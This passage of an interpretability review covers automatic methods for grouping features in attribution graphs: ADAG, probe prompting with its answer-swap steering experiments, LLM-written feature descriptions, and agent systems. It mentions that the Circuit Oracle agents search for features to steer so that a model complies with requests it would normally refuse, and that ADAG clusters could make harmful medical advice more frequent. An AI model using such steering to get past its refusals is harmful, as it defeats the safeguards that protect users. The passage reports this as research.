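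This agrees with earlier work, which found that models add by combining many rough rules. It also recovers more of the structure than *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, which groups features by their descriptions and whose groups for addition in Gemma-2-2B were too coarse to show the mechanism. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* also used ADAG's code to build graphs of neurons.

The steering results for addition were weaker. On 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single cluster changed the top answer, 42. Some small effects fit the labels. When the cluster "correct even operand sums" was removed, for example, the odd answers 41 and 43 appeared with probabilities of 2.8% and 1.5%. But removing a cluster labelled "first operand 86" reduced the probability of 42 to 81.6%, although 86 is not in the problem. If the model relies on many overlapping rules, removing one cluster at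 a time can't show how much each rule matters, so testing the mechanism would require removing several clusters together.

In a more practical test, the researchers found clusters in Llama whose activations they could change to make harmful medical advice much more or less frequent.

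## Automatic grouping from responses to test prompts

*ADAG* groups neurons by tracing their inputs and effects within each prompt. Another way to find out what a feature does is to run new prompts and see where it is active. Giuseppe Birardi and Gonçalo Paulo automate this with a method called probe prompting. Birardi described a first version in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* in November 2025. The revised version of June 2026, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, adds a large set of steering experiments.

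### Test prompts and signatures

The method starts from an attribution graph for Gemma-2-2B, computed with a public cross-layer transcoder. It keeps just enough of the most influential features to account for 95% of the total influence, typically 200 to 700. A language model then picks out the concepts in the original prompt and writes short test prompts about them, usually four or five.

A question about the capital of the state containing Warwick has five test prompts. The first describes Warwick as a city in Rhode Island, the second describes Providence as the capital of Rhode Island, and the third describes Rhode Island as a state. The last two define "capital city" and "state containing" without naming any place. A feature for Warwick should be active only on the first prompt, and a feature for Rhode Island on the first three. A feature for capitals in general should be active on the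 second prompt and on the definition of "capital city".

For each feature and test prompt, the program records the token with the highest activation and how concentrated the activation is:

sparsity = (peak − mean) / peak

A feature's sparsity is 0.9 if its activation is 10 on one token and 0 on nine others, and close to 0 if its activation is close to 10 on every token. The program also uses a fixed list to sort tokens into content words and function words, such as "is", "the" and "of".

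It then summarises each feature's behaviour over all the test prompts, including how often the peak falls on the same token and how often it falls on a function word. Birardi and Paulo call this summary a cross-prompt activation signature.

### The four roles

Fixed thresholds on the signature give each feature one of four roles. The first version lists these cut-offs:

- A dictionary feature responds to one particular word. Its peak falls on the same token in at least 80% of the test prompts.
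- A concept feature responds to several related words. One such feature is active on "Edward", on "Hopper" and on the title of Hopper's painting *Nighthawks*.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the sentence, with a median sparsity below 0.45.
- A "say X" feature peaks on function words in at least half of the test prompts, with a consistency score of at least 0.90, and belongs to layer 7 or later.

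The June version keeps the four roles but handles some early-layer features differently. If a feature fits several roles, a weighted score determines which one it gets.

The program names dictionary and concept features after the content word on which they are most active. Relationship features get names like "(capital) related". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

With these rules, a researcher who disagrees with any label can look up the threshold that produced it, which isn't possible when a language model or a clustering algorithm makes the decision.

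### A feature that seems to respond to "is"

One feature in layer 20 is most active on "is" and "the", in sentences on different subjects. The rules classify it as a "say X" feature because it peaks consistently on function words and is in a late layer. Someone who looked only at the highlighted tokens might conclude that it detects function words.

To find X, the program looks for the nearest content word within seven tokens of the peak. The direction depends on the function word, forward from "is" or "the" and backward from "of". This feature's highest activation, 63.31, comes immediately before the word "capital", so the program names it "Say (capital)".

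The name is inferred from the feature's position, so it can be wrong. The Claude 3.5 Haiku feature that is active before "Austin" but suppresses it would have much the same signature as a feature that promotes "Austin". The published rules would probably put both in the "Say (Austin)" group, because they don't use a feature's direct effect on the output.

### The Dallas graph

On the Dallas prompt, the program placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. Neuronpedia also has a version of this graph that a person grouped by hand:

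| Version | Features grouped | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

(The paper's appendix counts 22 features in the human version.)

The completeness and replacement scores both rise as more features are included, however the program groups them, so the higher scores don't show that it grouped the features better. In the first version's graph about Michael Jordan, three different ways of grouping the same features all gave a completeness score of about 0.81 and a replacement score of about 0.49.

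The human version achieves more than half the automatic version's replacement score with less than a twentieth as many features. The automatic groups average 57 features each, too many for a reader to check quickly.

Birardi also compared the groups for the Michael Jordan graph with those from two simple clustering methods, measuring how similarly the members of each group behave. Activation patterns within a group had a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.13 for clustering by cosine similarity and 0.42 for clustering by layer. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the rules form groups using the same kind of behaviour that the comparison measures.

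The Dallas graph has separate groups for "Dallas" and "Texas", an advantage over *ADAG*, which merged them when it analysed Llama. Test prompts can separate them because some mention Texas without Dallas. But the two systems studied different models, so the difference may not come entirely from the method.

The whole process takes 14 to 24 minutes per graph on one graphics processor, against one to two hours by hand.

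### Swapping answers

Birardi and Paulo tested the labels with swaps like the one in which Anthropic replaced Texas with California. Their questions covered four domains: the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book featuring a character, the founder of the company behind a product, and the first name of a painting's artist. Within each domain, they tried to turn every answer into every other answer. The 50 states give 50 × 49 = 2,450 swaps, and the other three domains give 90, 132 and 90. The total number of interventions was about 45,000, according to the conference abstract.

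To swap Austin for Sacramento, for example, the researchers multiplied the features in the relevant groups of the Dallas graph by −2 and those from the Oakland graph by 20. They then let the model generate ten tokens without freezing attention. In one of the clearest successes, a swap from Nike to Tesla, the model gave "Elon" as its first token with a probability of 82%, and "Phil", for Nike's founder Phil Knight, disappeared.

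The definition of success is loose. A swap counts as a success if the full answer or one of its main words appears anywhere in the output, or if the first token is part of the answer. The researchers adopted this definition after checking outputs that a stricter rule had counted as failures and judging most of them correct. Some doubtful cases also count, such as a painting swap in which "Claude" never exceeded a probability of about 6% and "Georges" remained the stronger candidate.

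Strong interventions can change a model's answer regardless of whether the labels are correct, so the researchers used two controls. The first replaces the labelled features with the same number of random features from outside the labelled groups, distributed over layers in the same way. This tests whether any similar set of features would have the same effect.

Random features could fail just because they have less influence on the answer. The second control therefore uses the most influential features in each graph, adding them from the strongest down until their total influence equals that of the labelled features. If these features did as well as the labelled groups, the labels would add nothing beyond a ranking by influence.

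Making the original answer disappear means little, because random features often did it too. With all the relevant groups included and a factor of 20, labelled features removed the original capital in 93% of swaps between states, and random features removed it in 83%. For books, random features removed the original author more often than labelled ones did, in 88% of swaps compared with 64%. Labelled and random features differed much more in producing the new answer, which labelled features did in 31.4% of swaps between states and random features in 4.6%.

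These figures support the reasoning behind the Texas–California swap, which is that a specific new answer is much better evidence for a label than the loss of the old one.

### How searching changes the results

Each question involves three concepts, or fields. In the Dallas question, they are the city in the prompt, the state that links it to the answer, and the capital. Birardi and Paulo tried each field alone, each pair, and all three together, seven combinations in all.

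Leaving out the field named in the prompt often helped. For states, using only the state and capital groups raised the success rate from 31.5% to 43.6%. For books, using the book and author groups without the character raised it from 5.6% to 66.7%. Using the book groups alone gave 63.3%, so changing the book was usually enough to change the author. This supports the view that the model identifies the book as an intermediate step in finding the author.

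The researchers suggest that features for the item in the prompt represent what the model is reading and interfere with the features that determine what it should produce. For example, using all three fields in a swap from Minnesota to Florida made the model begin its answer with "Beach".

They also searched for a steering strength that worked. If a swap failed at a factor of 20, they tried seven values from 0.1 to 20 and stopped at the first success. If none worked, they tried six more in the range where the model's output changed fastest. Lower factors often helped because 20 was too disruptive. In some swaps towards Oklahoma, a factor of 20 made the model start with a fragment of computer code and then name Tulsa, while a factor of 5 gave "Oklahoma City".

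The table shows how much the searches contribute, with success rates in per cent:

| Domain | All fields, factor 20 | All fields, strength search | Best fields and strength | Random features, strength search | Most influential features, strength search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States | 31.4 | 43.1 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 6.7 | 15.6 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 23.5 | 25.8 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
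| Paintings | 4.4 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The paper's headline figures are for the best fields and strength, so a swap counts as successful if any setting produced the desired answer. These figures measure how often a suitable setting exists, and someone who had to choose the settings in advance would do worse. With the best single combination for each domain and a factor of 20, the rates were 43.6%, 66.7%, 34.1% and 6.7%.

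The search for the controls covered strength but not fields, so the second column of results gives the fairest comparison. Labelled groups still do far better for states and clearly better for products. For books, they succeed in 14 of 90 swaps, compared with 4 for the most influential features, a much smaller gap than the headline figure suggests. For paintings, there is little difference.

Some of the control figures are uncertain. Random features succeeded in 4.6% of state swaps at a fixed strength, but in only 0.7% when the researchers took the best of three random sets and searched over strengths. Extra attempts can't reduce the number of successes, so the two figures probably come from different scoring rules. The higher figure would not change the conclusion for states. If a random set had a 4.6% chance of success and the researchers could make seven independent attempts, they would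 succeed at least once in

1 − (1 − 0.046)⁷ ≈ 28%

of swaps. Labelled groups reached 69.8% with seven combinations of fields at a fixed strength.

The comparison between the labelled groups and the most influential features covers only 56 of the 90 painting swaps and, judging by the published counts, 90 of the 132 product swaps. For paintings, the labelled groups' advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

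According to the conference abstract, the labelled groups behave as predicted in all four domains. That is too strong for paintings, where Birardi and Paulo themselves call the evidence weak. The answers in the paintings domain are common first names, and 17% of the nodes in its graphs are error nodes.

### Human and machine groups compared

The researchers also compared the machine's groups directly with the human ones from the Dallas graph. They took questions about the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to "Austin" using one set or the other. In both cases, they suppressed the original answer with the machine's groups for that state, so the experiment compares only the groups that promote the new answer.

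The machine's groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 states and the human groups for 38. Neither is clearly better on this evidence, and the experiment tested only one target answer. But attempts with the human groups amplified four features on average, compared with about 97 for the machine's groups, so many of the machine's features may be unnecessary for producing the answer.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the names of the human groups, and the number of successes fell to zero. The search over fields selects groups by name, so with shuffled names it amplified the wrong features. This shows that the names were informative. But the control isn't perfectly matched, because the features it selected had, on average, less than a third as much influence as those selected under the correct names.

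Using the most influential features of the Dallas graph instead succeeded for at most six states. In an earlier version of this control, Birardi and Paulo used the machine's labels to choose among combinations of fields. The top 200 features then succeeded for 82% of states, the same rate as the machine's own groups. Without the labels, they succeeded for 2%. Birardi and Paulo consider the version with labels unfair and report the version without them as their result. The two tests suggest that the labels are useful mainly because they let a researcher select the right features from a large set.

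### When the labels don't fit

Groups made by fixed rules are easy to compare across prompts. When a feature appeared in the graphs of two different states, the program gave it the same group name in both graphs 77% of the time, a corresponding name (such as "Texas" in one and "California" in the other) 16% of the time, and an unrelated name 7% of the time. For books, 40% of the names were unrelated, which the researchers attribute partly to trouble matching literary names.

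They treat the corresponding names as correct, but fifteen features are in "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and in "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. A feature writes the same information on every prompt, so these features can't specifically promote Austin in one case and Sacramento in the other. They probably promote something the two answers share, such as being the name of a capital. The labels look more specific than the features are because the program takes each name from test prompts written for one question.

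Failed swaps reveal other features that affect the answer but are poorly labelled. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, which is in Kansas but isn't the capital. The "Kansas" features seem to represent cities in the state without singling out Topeka. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the researchers amplified groups labelled as the company. The model then gave "Rift", the name of the company's headset, a probability of about 55%, while the founder's first name, "Palmer", hardly became more likely.

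### Thresholds and scope

Because people set the thresholds by hand, the groups could depend on arbitrary choices. Birardi and Paulo tested this on about 8,000 features by moving each of the four main thresholds up or down by 10%. No change affected the roles of more than 1.5% of the features, so the exact values seem to have little effect on the groups.

The number of roles is more questionable. When the researchers did not fix the number of groups in advance, clustering algorithms selected between 8 and 13 for the same data. With four clusters, agreement with the hand-made roles was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The four roles therefore capture some real structure but merge kinds of features that behave differently. For example, dictionary features split into two groups.

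All the experiments use short factual questions, one small model and one transcoder dictionary. The naming rules suit sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y", where a function word comes just before the answer. It is unclear how well they would work on arithmetic or poetry. The list of function words is specific to English. On a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", the method produced no valid groups until Birardi added French test prompts and function words.

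The method also can't name concepts that don't occur in its test prompts. If the language model leaves out a concept, the feature for that concept may be named after another word that happens to activate it. In the first version, the program named one feature "(texas) related" where Neuronpedia's automatic label was "AssemblyCulture". Birardi supports the new name by noting that the feature's most strongly activating text is a Texas government document. That is only one text, and it could also fit a feature for legislatures or official documents.

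## Automatic grouping by a language model that reads feature descriptions

*ADAG* and probe prompting both take new measurements of every feature before grouping it. A simpler approach is to describe each feature in words and ask a language model which descriptions belong together. Ameen Patel, Max Zhang and Nathan Hu do this in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (August 2026). They treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses and looked for the simplest method that would give a reader some insight into a model's computation.

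They study Gemma-2-2B with public per-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI, writes the descriptions and forms the groups.

### Describing the features

For each feature in the pruned graph, GPT-5 mini gets five texts that activate the feature, along with lists of the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses most. The model also gets the prompt that the graph explains, but only to resolve ambiguities. It returns a label of up to five words, followed by a short elaboration.

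In the Dallas graph, for example, one feature got the label "Texas (state)". Another got "say capital city" because it is active on words like "in" and "from" before place names and promotes the names of capitals. According to the instructions, "say X" is a stronger claim than "X", so GPT-5 mini should use "X" when the evidence is unclear.

To check the descriptions, Patel and colleagues gave a language model the evidence for one feature and ten possible descriptions. The model picked the right one 79.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of the errors may be harmless, since a graph can contain several Texas features with nearly interchangeable descriptions. Others presumably reflect bad descriptions, which the grouping step can't correct because it has no other information about the features.

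Friedman and Song make a similar objection. They cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that automatic descriptions can fail to predict the effects of interventions. They argue that any grouping based on such descriptions has the same problem.

### Forming the groups

GPT-5 mini then groups the features in three phases. In each phase, it also gets the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens.

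1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups and assigns features to them.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. Each feature joins an existing group or stays ungrouped, and only rarely starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, moving misplaced features, improving names and dissolving irrelevant groups.

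The instructions are long and turn several of the preferences of human annotators into explicit rules:

- Keep features for "X" apart from features for "say X", and keep "suppress X" apart from both.
- Leave weak, isolated or noisy features ungrouped.
- Don't form groups for grammar or sentence structure, such as "say a preposition".
- Use the most specific name that the descriptions support. "Say California" is better than "say a place" if the descriptions consistently mention California.
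- Take names from the descriptions of a group's members and not from the prompt or the answer.
- Keep two groups separate if the difference helps explain why the model chose one output over another.

The last rule makes the level of detail depend on the prompt. On the Dallas question, GPT-5 mini might merge several neighbouring states into one group but keep Texas separate. It is also supposed to keep groups for alternatives to the correct answer, since these may show which other answers the model under study represented.

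Some features respond to a sense of a word that the prompt doesn't use. One feature in the Dallas graph is active on "capital" in texts about loans and financial markets. The question isn't about finance, but the feature is active because the prompt contains the word "capital". If GPT-5 mini has put such features in separate groups, it merges those groups into one called "capital (general)".

This works because the description shows how the feature relates to the prompt. The polysemantic "synergy" feature in Ameisen and colleagues' Michael Jordan group would be harder to place. A description based on five strongly activating texts might mention only "synergy", which would give GPT-5 mini no basis for grouping the feature with Jordan.

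The instructions also suit some prompts better than others. They rule out "say 'is'" as a group, which makes sense for a question about capitals, where "is" only links the subject to the answer. But Patel and colleagues also evaluate on the prompt "The girl that the teacher sees", where the expected next word is "is". A researcher studying this prompt would want to see the features that promote "is" and those that track whether the subject is singular. The general instructions make an exception for grammar that is central to the prompt, but the instructions for the first phase forbid grammatical groups "under any circumstances".

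### Comparison with human groups

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human ones on 15 graphs from Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library. They adapted two tests from automated interpretability and applied them in the same way to human and machine groups. A language model described every feature in a group, then summarised these descriptions in a single description of the group. The tests therefore compare which features people and the pipeline grouped together, not the names they gave the groups.

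The feature detection score is how often a language model judge, given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, picks the one that belongs to a member of the group. For the text detection score, the judge gets the group's description and ten texts with the activating tokens marked, and has to pick the five that activate features in the group. The wrong options in both tests come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

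The table shows averages over the 15 graphs. The pipeline can process any number of features, so the researchers ran it on the 50, 100 or 200 most influential ones, and on the whole pruned graph.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
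| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

The versions with 50 and 100 features are the best comparison because their groups are about as large as the human ones. They do much better than the human groups on feature detection and about equally well on text detection, where the judge finds roughly four of the five correct texts for either kind of group.

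The feature detection test probably favours the pipeline, because GPT-5 mini formed the groups by matching descriptions and the judge also matches descriptions. People can use other evidence to group features. For example, someone studying an acronym might put a feature described as "academic citations" in the group "say G" because it has a strong edge to the token "G". The judge isn't given this edge, so it would have no reason to choose the feature. GPT-5 mini would probably have left the feature ungrouped, so it would never be a correct answer in the test of the pipeline's groups. A method can therefore improve its score by leaving out features that are hard to describe.

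The choice of wrong options may also affect the scores. People grouped only about 34 of the several hundred features in each graph, and many of the rest could fit one of their groups. If an ungrouped Texas feature appears among the wrong options for "Texas", the judge may reasonably pick it. When the pipeline has processed the whole graph, most of the Texas features should already be in the group. This would explain why the pipeline's score stays between 80% and 84% for up to 200 features and then rises to 93.4% for the full graph.

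Text detection is a fairer test because the judge reads the original texts. It shows almost no difference between the pipeline's groups and the human ones, and which score higher depends on the judge. For the full graphs, the pipeline's groups scored slightly higher with GPT-5 mini (83.2% to 81.8%), while the human groups scored slightly higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash (81.9% to 81.3%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (72.0% to 70.9%). This supports the claim in the paper's abstract that the pipeline's groups are as interpretable as human ones, but not that they are more interpretable.

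The 15 graphs are also less varied than they could be, because five of them cover only two questions. Three are about which sport Michael Jordan plays, in English, French and Spanish, and two are about which season follows spring, in different languages.

The published side-by-side examples show some useful differences between the human and automatic groups. In the French graph about Jordan, the pipeline found a group missing from the human version, "say football", which competes with the answer. In one of the graphs about seasons, people made a general group for words about times of year, while the pipeline found a more specific group, "say summer". The researchers show eight of the 15 graphs, none of which covers the grammar prompts or the two addition problems.

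### Finding the intermediate step

Patel and colleagues then tested whether the pipeline would find a group for the intermediate step in 100 questions like the one about Dallas. That step is a U.S. state in half of the questions and a country in the other half, as in "The capital of the country containing Munich is".

The pipeline made a group for the expected state or country for 97 of the 100 questions. To check this, a program compared the group names with the expected state or country, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand, such as when it failed to match "Portuguese" with "Portugal". The researchers also inspected the other three graphs. Two contained relevant features that the pipeline had failed to group, and the third contained none after pruning.

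A weakness of the test is that GPT-5 mini can infer Texas from the mention of Dallas in the prompt, which is part of its input when it describes and groups the features. This might lead it to describe a vague feature as related to Texas. The rule about taking names only from the descriptions reduces this risk in the grouping phases, but the descriptions themselves could be biased. One way to check would be to have GPT-5 mini describe the features without the prompt and see whether the pipeline still finds the intermediate step.

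For a question about Burlington, GPT-5 mini found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but no such group among the studied model's neurons. This is some evidence that it doesn't just make up the groups that the question suggests.

Patel and colleagues also tested the groups by steering. They used constrained patching to either zero or double the activations of the features in the intermediate group. Zeroing them reduced the probability of the correct answer and doubling them increased it, both for questions that Gemma normally answers correctly and for those it gets wrong.

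The increase in the right answer's probability is better evidence for the labels than the decrease, which could result from general damage, as with Birardi and Paulo's random features. Damage is less likely to raise that probability, especially when the model would otherwise get the answer wrong. But doubling a broader group for American places might also raise it, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. Replacing one state's group with another's, as in the Texas–California swap, would test the labels more specifically.

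The 97% figure applies only to questions that have a known intermediate step and nearly the same form. The researchers did not check whether the other groups in each graph made sense, and a group for the right state can be present even when the model gives the wrong answer. The result shows that the pipeline is good at finding a particular concept when the graph contains features for it, but not how often it would find an unfamiliar mechanism.

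### Neurons and transcoder features

The pipeline needs only descriptions, so it can also work with neurons. Patel and colleagues ran it on the same 100 questions using neuron graphs built with *ADAG*'s code. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs may have unrelated meanings, so the researchers described each sign separately and used the description that matched the neuron's sign on the prompt.

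GPT-5 mini grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. The researchers suggest that many neurons lack a clear concept. They used about 150 neurons per graph so that the number grouped (32 on average) would be close to the number for transcoder features (27).

The percentages are hard to compare because the transcoder graphs had only about 45 features, and less influential nodes are less likely to join a group. In the comparison with human groups, the pipeline grouped 54% of the top 50 transcoder features but 45% of the top 150. Even 45% is about twice the figure for neurons, so the type of node seems to matter, although the two figures come from graphs for different prompts.

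The neuron graphs also lacked some informative groups. For the question about Wilmington, which is in Delaware, only the transcoder graph had groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey.

Neurons may still be suitable for supernodes. A neuron with several unrelated meanings can have a clear role on a particular prompt, and *ADAG* groups neurons by that role without first describing each one. The low percentage may reflect the difficulty of describing neurons as much as any lack of structure in the circuit.

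### Cost and a search through Wikipedia

The pipeline costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with 585. At these prices, annotating 1,000 graphs would cost between $50 and $600, while reading them by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

The difference is large enough that most objections wouldn't eliminate it, but the two figures don't cover the same work. Someone who reads a graph by hand also follows its paths and arrives at an explanation. The pipeline only produces named groups, which a person still has to interpret. If interpretation took ten minutes per graph, 1,000 graphs would require about 167 hours.

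The savings also depend on pruning the graphs heavily. For the questions about capitals, the researchers used a threshold of 0.4, so the remaining nodes accounted for roughly 40% of the influence on the output. Features for the intermediate step remained in 99 of the 100 graphs. On less familiar prompts, nobody would know whether the important features had survived.

To see what automatic annotation makes possible, Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. (An earlier abstract describes a search of 200.) They chose passages where Gemma's most likely next word was correct but had a probability of at most 80%, and they excluded words like "the" and "of". These filters removed many cases where the answer was trivial or forced by the grammar.

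GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, then rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

- whether the graph contained a hidden intermediate concept or several steps of reasoning;
- whether the model seemed to compute several possible answers in parallel;
- whether the main groups represented abstract concepts and did more than repeat words from the prompt;
- whether the mechanism differed from what a knowledgeable person would expect;
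- whether there was any other interesting structure.

The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs to read, and found two of them interesting. The first was for a passage that begins "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The passage doesn't mention water, but the graph contained several groups related to rivers. When the researchers let Gemma write more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the river features reflect planning.

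This hypothesis is reasonable, but a simpler one is that the features just represent the meaning of the word the model is about to write, without any plan for the rest of the phrase, since "North Fork" is often part of a river's name. Researchers could run a test like the one Lindsey and colleagues ran on the rhyming couplet, suppressing the river features only when the model writes "Fork" and checking whether it still goes on to name a river.

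The second graph was for a sentence about a film that won the Academy Award for Best "Animated" something. Gemma's most likely continuations were all award categories, and the graph had a group of features for each. The researchers interpret this as Gemma promoting several answers in parallel.

Two interesting graphs out of ten is hard to judge without knowing how many a random ten would contain. If the proportion were similar, GPT-5.4's ratings would have added nothing. Reading a random sample of the other 990 graphs would help answer this and give an estimate of how many interesting ones the ratings missed. Even so, the search reduced the number of graphs people had to read from 1,000 to ten, and missing some matters little to someone who only wants a few good hypotheses.

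### Failure on addition

Addition is a harder test of the pipeline because earlier research gives a fairly detailed idea of what a good annotation should contain. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that computes its last digit exactly.

Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers and found neither path. The groups they show for 114 + 405 and 60 + 90 don't explain how the model gets the answer. They have names like "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits", and one, "plus as 'at least'", is about the use of the sign in expressions like "50+".

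A language model then classified the names of all 1,885 groups:

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface tokens, such as particular digits | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 0.6% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The language model's groups still did well on the automatic tests. On 20 of the graphs, they scored 70% for text detection and 87% for feature detection. Human groups scored 66.6% for feature detection on the 15 reference graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the mechanism. For example, features that are active on the digit 4 form a coherent group, and a judge can easily recognise its members.

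If groups that explain nothing can score 87%, then the score of 80.8% in the earlier comparison is weak evidence that the pipeline's groups are as useful as human ones. The 97 recovered intermediate steps are better evidence, because in that test the groups had to contain something specific.

The descriptions are a likely cause of the failure. Example texts had already misled Anthropic's researchers about the "_6 + _9" feature. GPT-5 mini has only five texts per feature, and those may not contain an explicit addition.

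But the pipeline may not be the only cause. The two paths come from studies of other models, and Gemma-2-2B might add differently, or its transcoders might lack the relevant features. The two published examples also require only the first digit of the sum, so features for the last digit may have little influence. And the classification used only the groups' names, so it would miss a group with the right features but a vague name. Someone would have to look for the arithmetic features in these graphs by hand to know whether the pipeline overlooked them.

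Patel and colleagues think that describing features and then grouping the descriptions could still work for addition if both steps were improved. A natural start would be to give GPT-5 mini each feature's activations on a set of addition problems.

### Layers, positions and edges

Even accurate descriptions would leave out much of what is in a graph. The researchers note that their pipeline ignores each feature's layer and token position, as well as the edges between features. It also doesn't work backwards from the output, which people often do.

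Ignoring layers sometimes helps. Per-layer transcoders often learn the same concept several times, and the repeated features will probably have similar descriptions, so GPT-5 mini can group them. It can also separate "Dallas" from "Texas", which *ADAG* merged on Llama, because different texts activate them.

Layers and positions matter when features with similar descriptions have different functions. In the analogy "Mexico:peso :: US:", for example, one currency feature might be active on "peso" and represent that word, while another might be active on the final colon and help produce the answer. If both are described as "currencies", the pipeline cannot tell them apart.

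The lack of edges is more serious because edges show how the groups are connected. The groups "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" would appear even if Gemma went directly from Dallas to Austin and the Texas features contributed little, but a reader who sees them will naturally imagine a chain from one to the next. Researchers can calculate the edges between groups afterwards, but those edges don't affect which features are grouped together.

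Without edges, the pipeline also can't check whether the features in a group have effects with the same sign. It has some protection against grouping a feature that is active before "Austin" but suppresses it with features that promote "Austin". GPT-5 mini's input includes the tokens each feature suppresses, and it is required to keep "suppress Austin" apart from "say Austin". But this only works if its description of the feature includes the suppressed token.

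The post *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* starts instead with the connections in a graph, using a technique from systems biology to look for small patterns that recur. Its open-source tool works on any graph from Neuronpedia. Such patterns could help researchers compare graphs that contain different features, but someone still has to find out what the features mean.

### Agents that answer questions about a graph

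*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026), instead uses edges to answer questions about a model, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. A person asks the question in ordinary language, and several language-model agents look for the answer by moving from node to node through the attribution graph. For a new kind of task, the user writes a "skill" made up of instructions and suitable tools, such as one for steering features. The agents need no additional training.

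Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks:

- Detecting spurious features. A probe can learn to rely on something irrelevant that happened to be common in its training data. The agents look for signs of this in the probe's circuit.
- Finding hidden knowledge. The target models had been through fine-tuning for a version of the game Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The agents try to discover the word.
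- Jailbreaking. The agents look for features they can change to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

Tan and colleagues report that on each of the three tasks, the system did about as well as, or better than, methods that were built only for that task and don't use attribution graphs. This is encouraging for a general system.

The agents' success is weaker evidence that the graph was useful, because a capable agent might guess the secret word from the hints alone, or read a list of labels to find features to steer. The best control would be the same agents with the same tools but without the graph, or with a graph whose edges had been shuffled. If they did equally well, the agents' general ability would explain the results better than the graph does.

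Agents like these may need supernodes less when they read a graph. People group features partly because they can't keep hundreds of nodes in mind, but a language model can read several hundred short descriptions at once and decide which features belong together for each question. A fixed set of groups might hide a distinction that matters for the next question.

Groups are still useful for interventions. Friedman and Song point out that changing a single feature rarely has much effect on the output, because a concept is usually split across several features. An agent that steers a model will therefore often have to find a set of related features, in effect a supernode, and change them together.

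People also need to be able to check the answer. If an agent reports that a probe relies on spurious features, a diagram with a few named groups lets a reader see which features the agent means and test them. Without the diagram, a written answer would have to list the nodes and edges that support it, and the reader would again have to inspect individual features. Named groups also let researchers count how often a mechanism occurs across many graphs, if the names are consistent.

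Systems that don't use a graph at all are harder to check. In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, researchers insert a model's activations into the prompt of a second language model, which answers questions about them. Readers have no features or edges to follow, so the answers have to be tested by other means.

One way researchers can test agents is to give them circuits whose workings are already known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 partly artificial transformer circuits, with 163 annotations of what individual components do. It tests only how well agents explain components in circuits that have already been found. A similar benchmark for supernodes would need circuits in which several features share a known role. It could then measure directly whether a method groups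 the right features.
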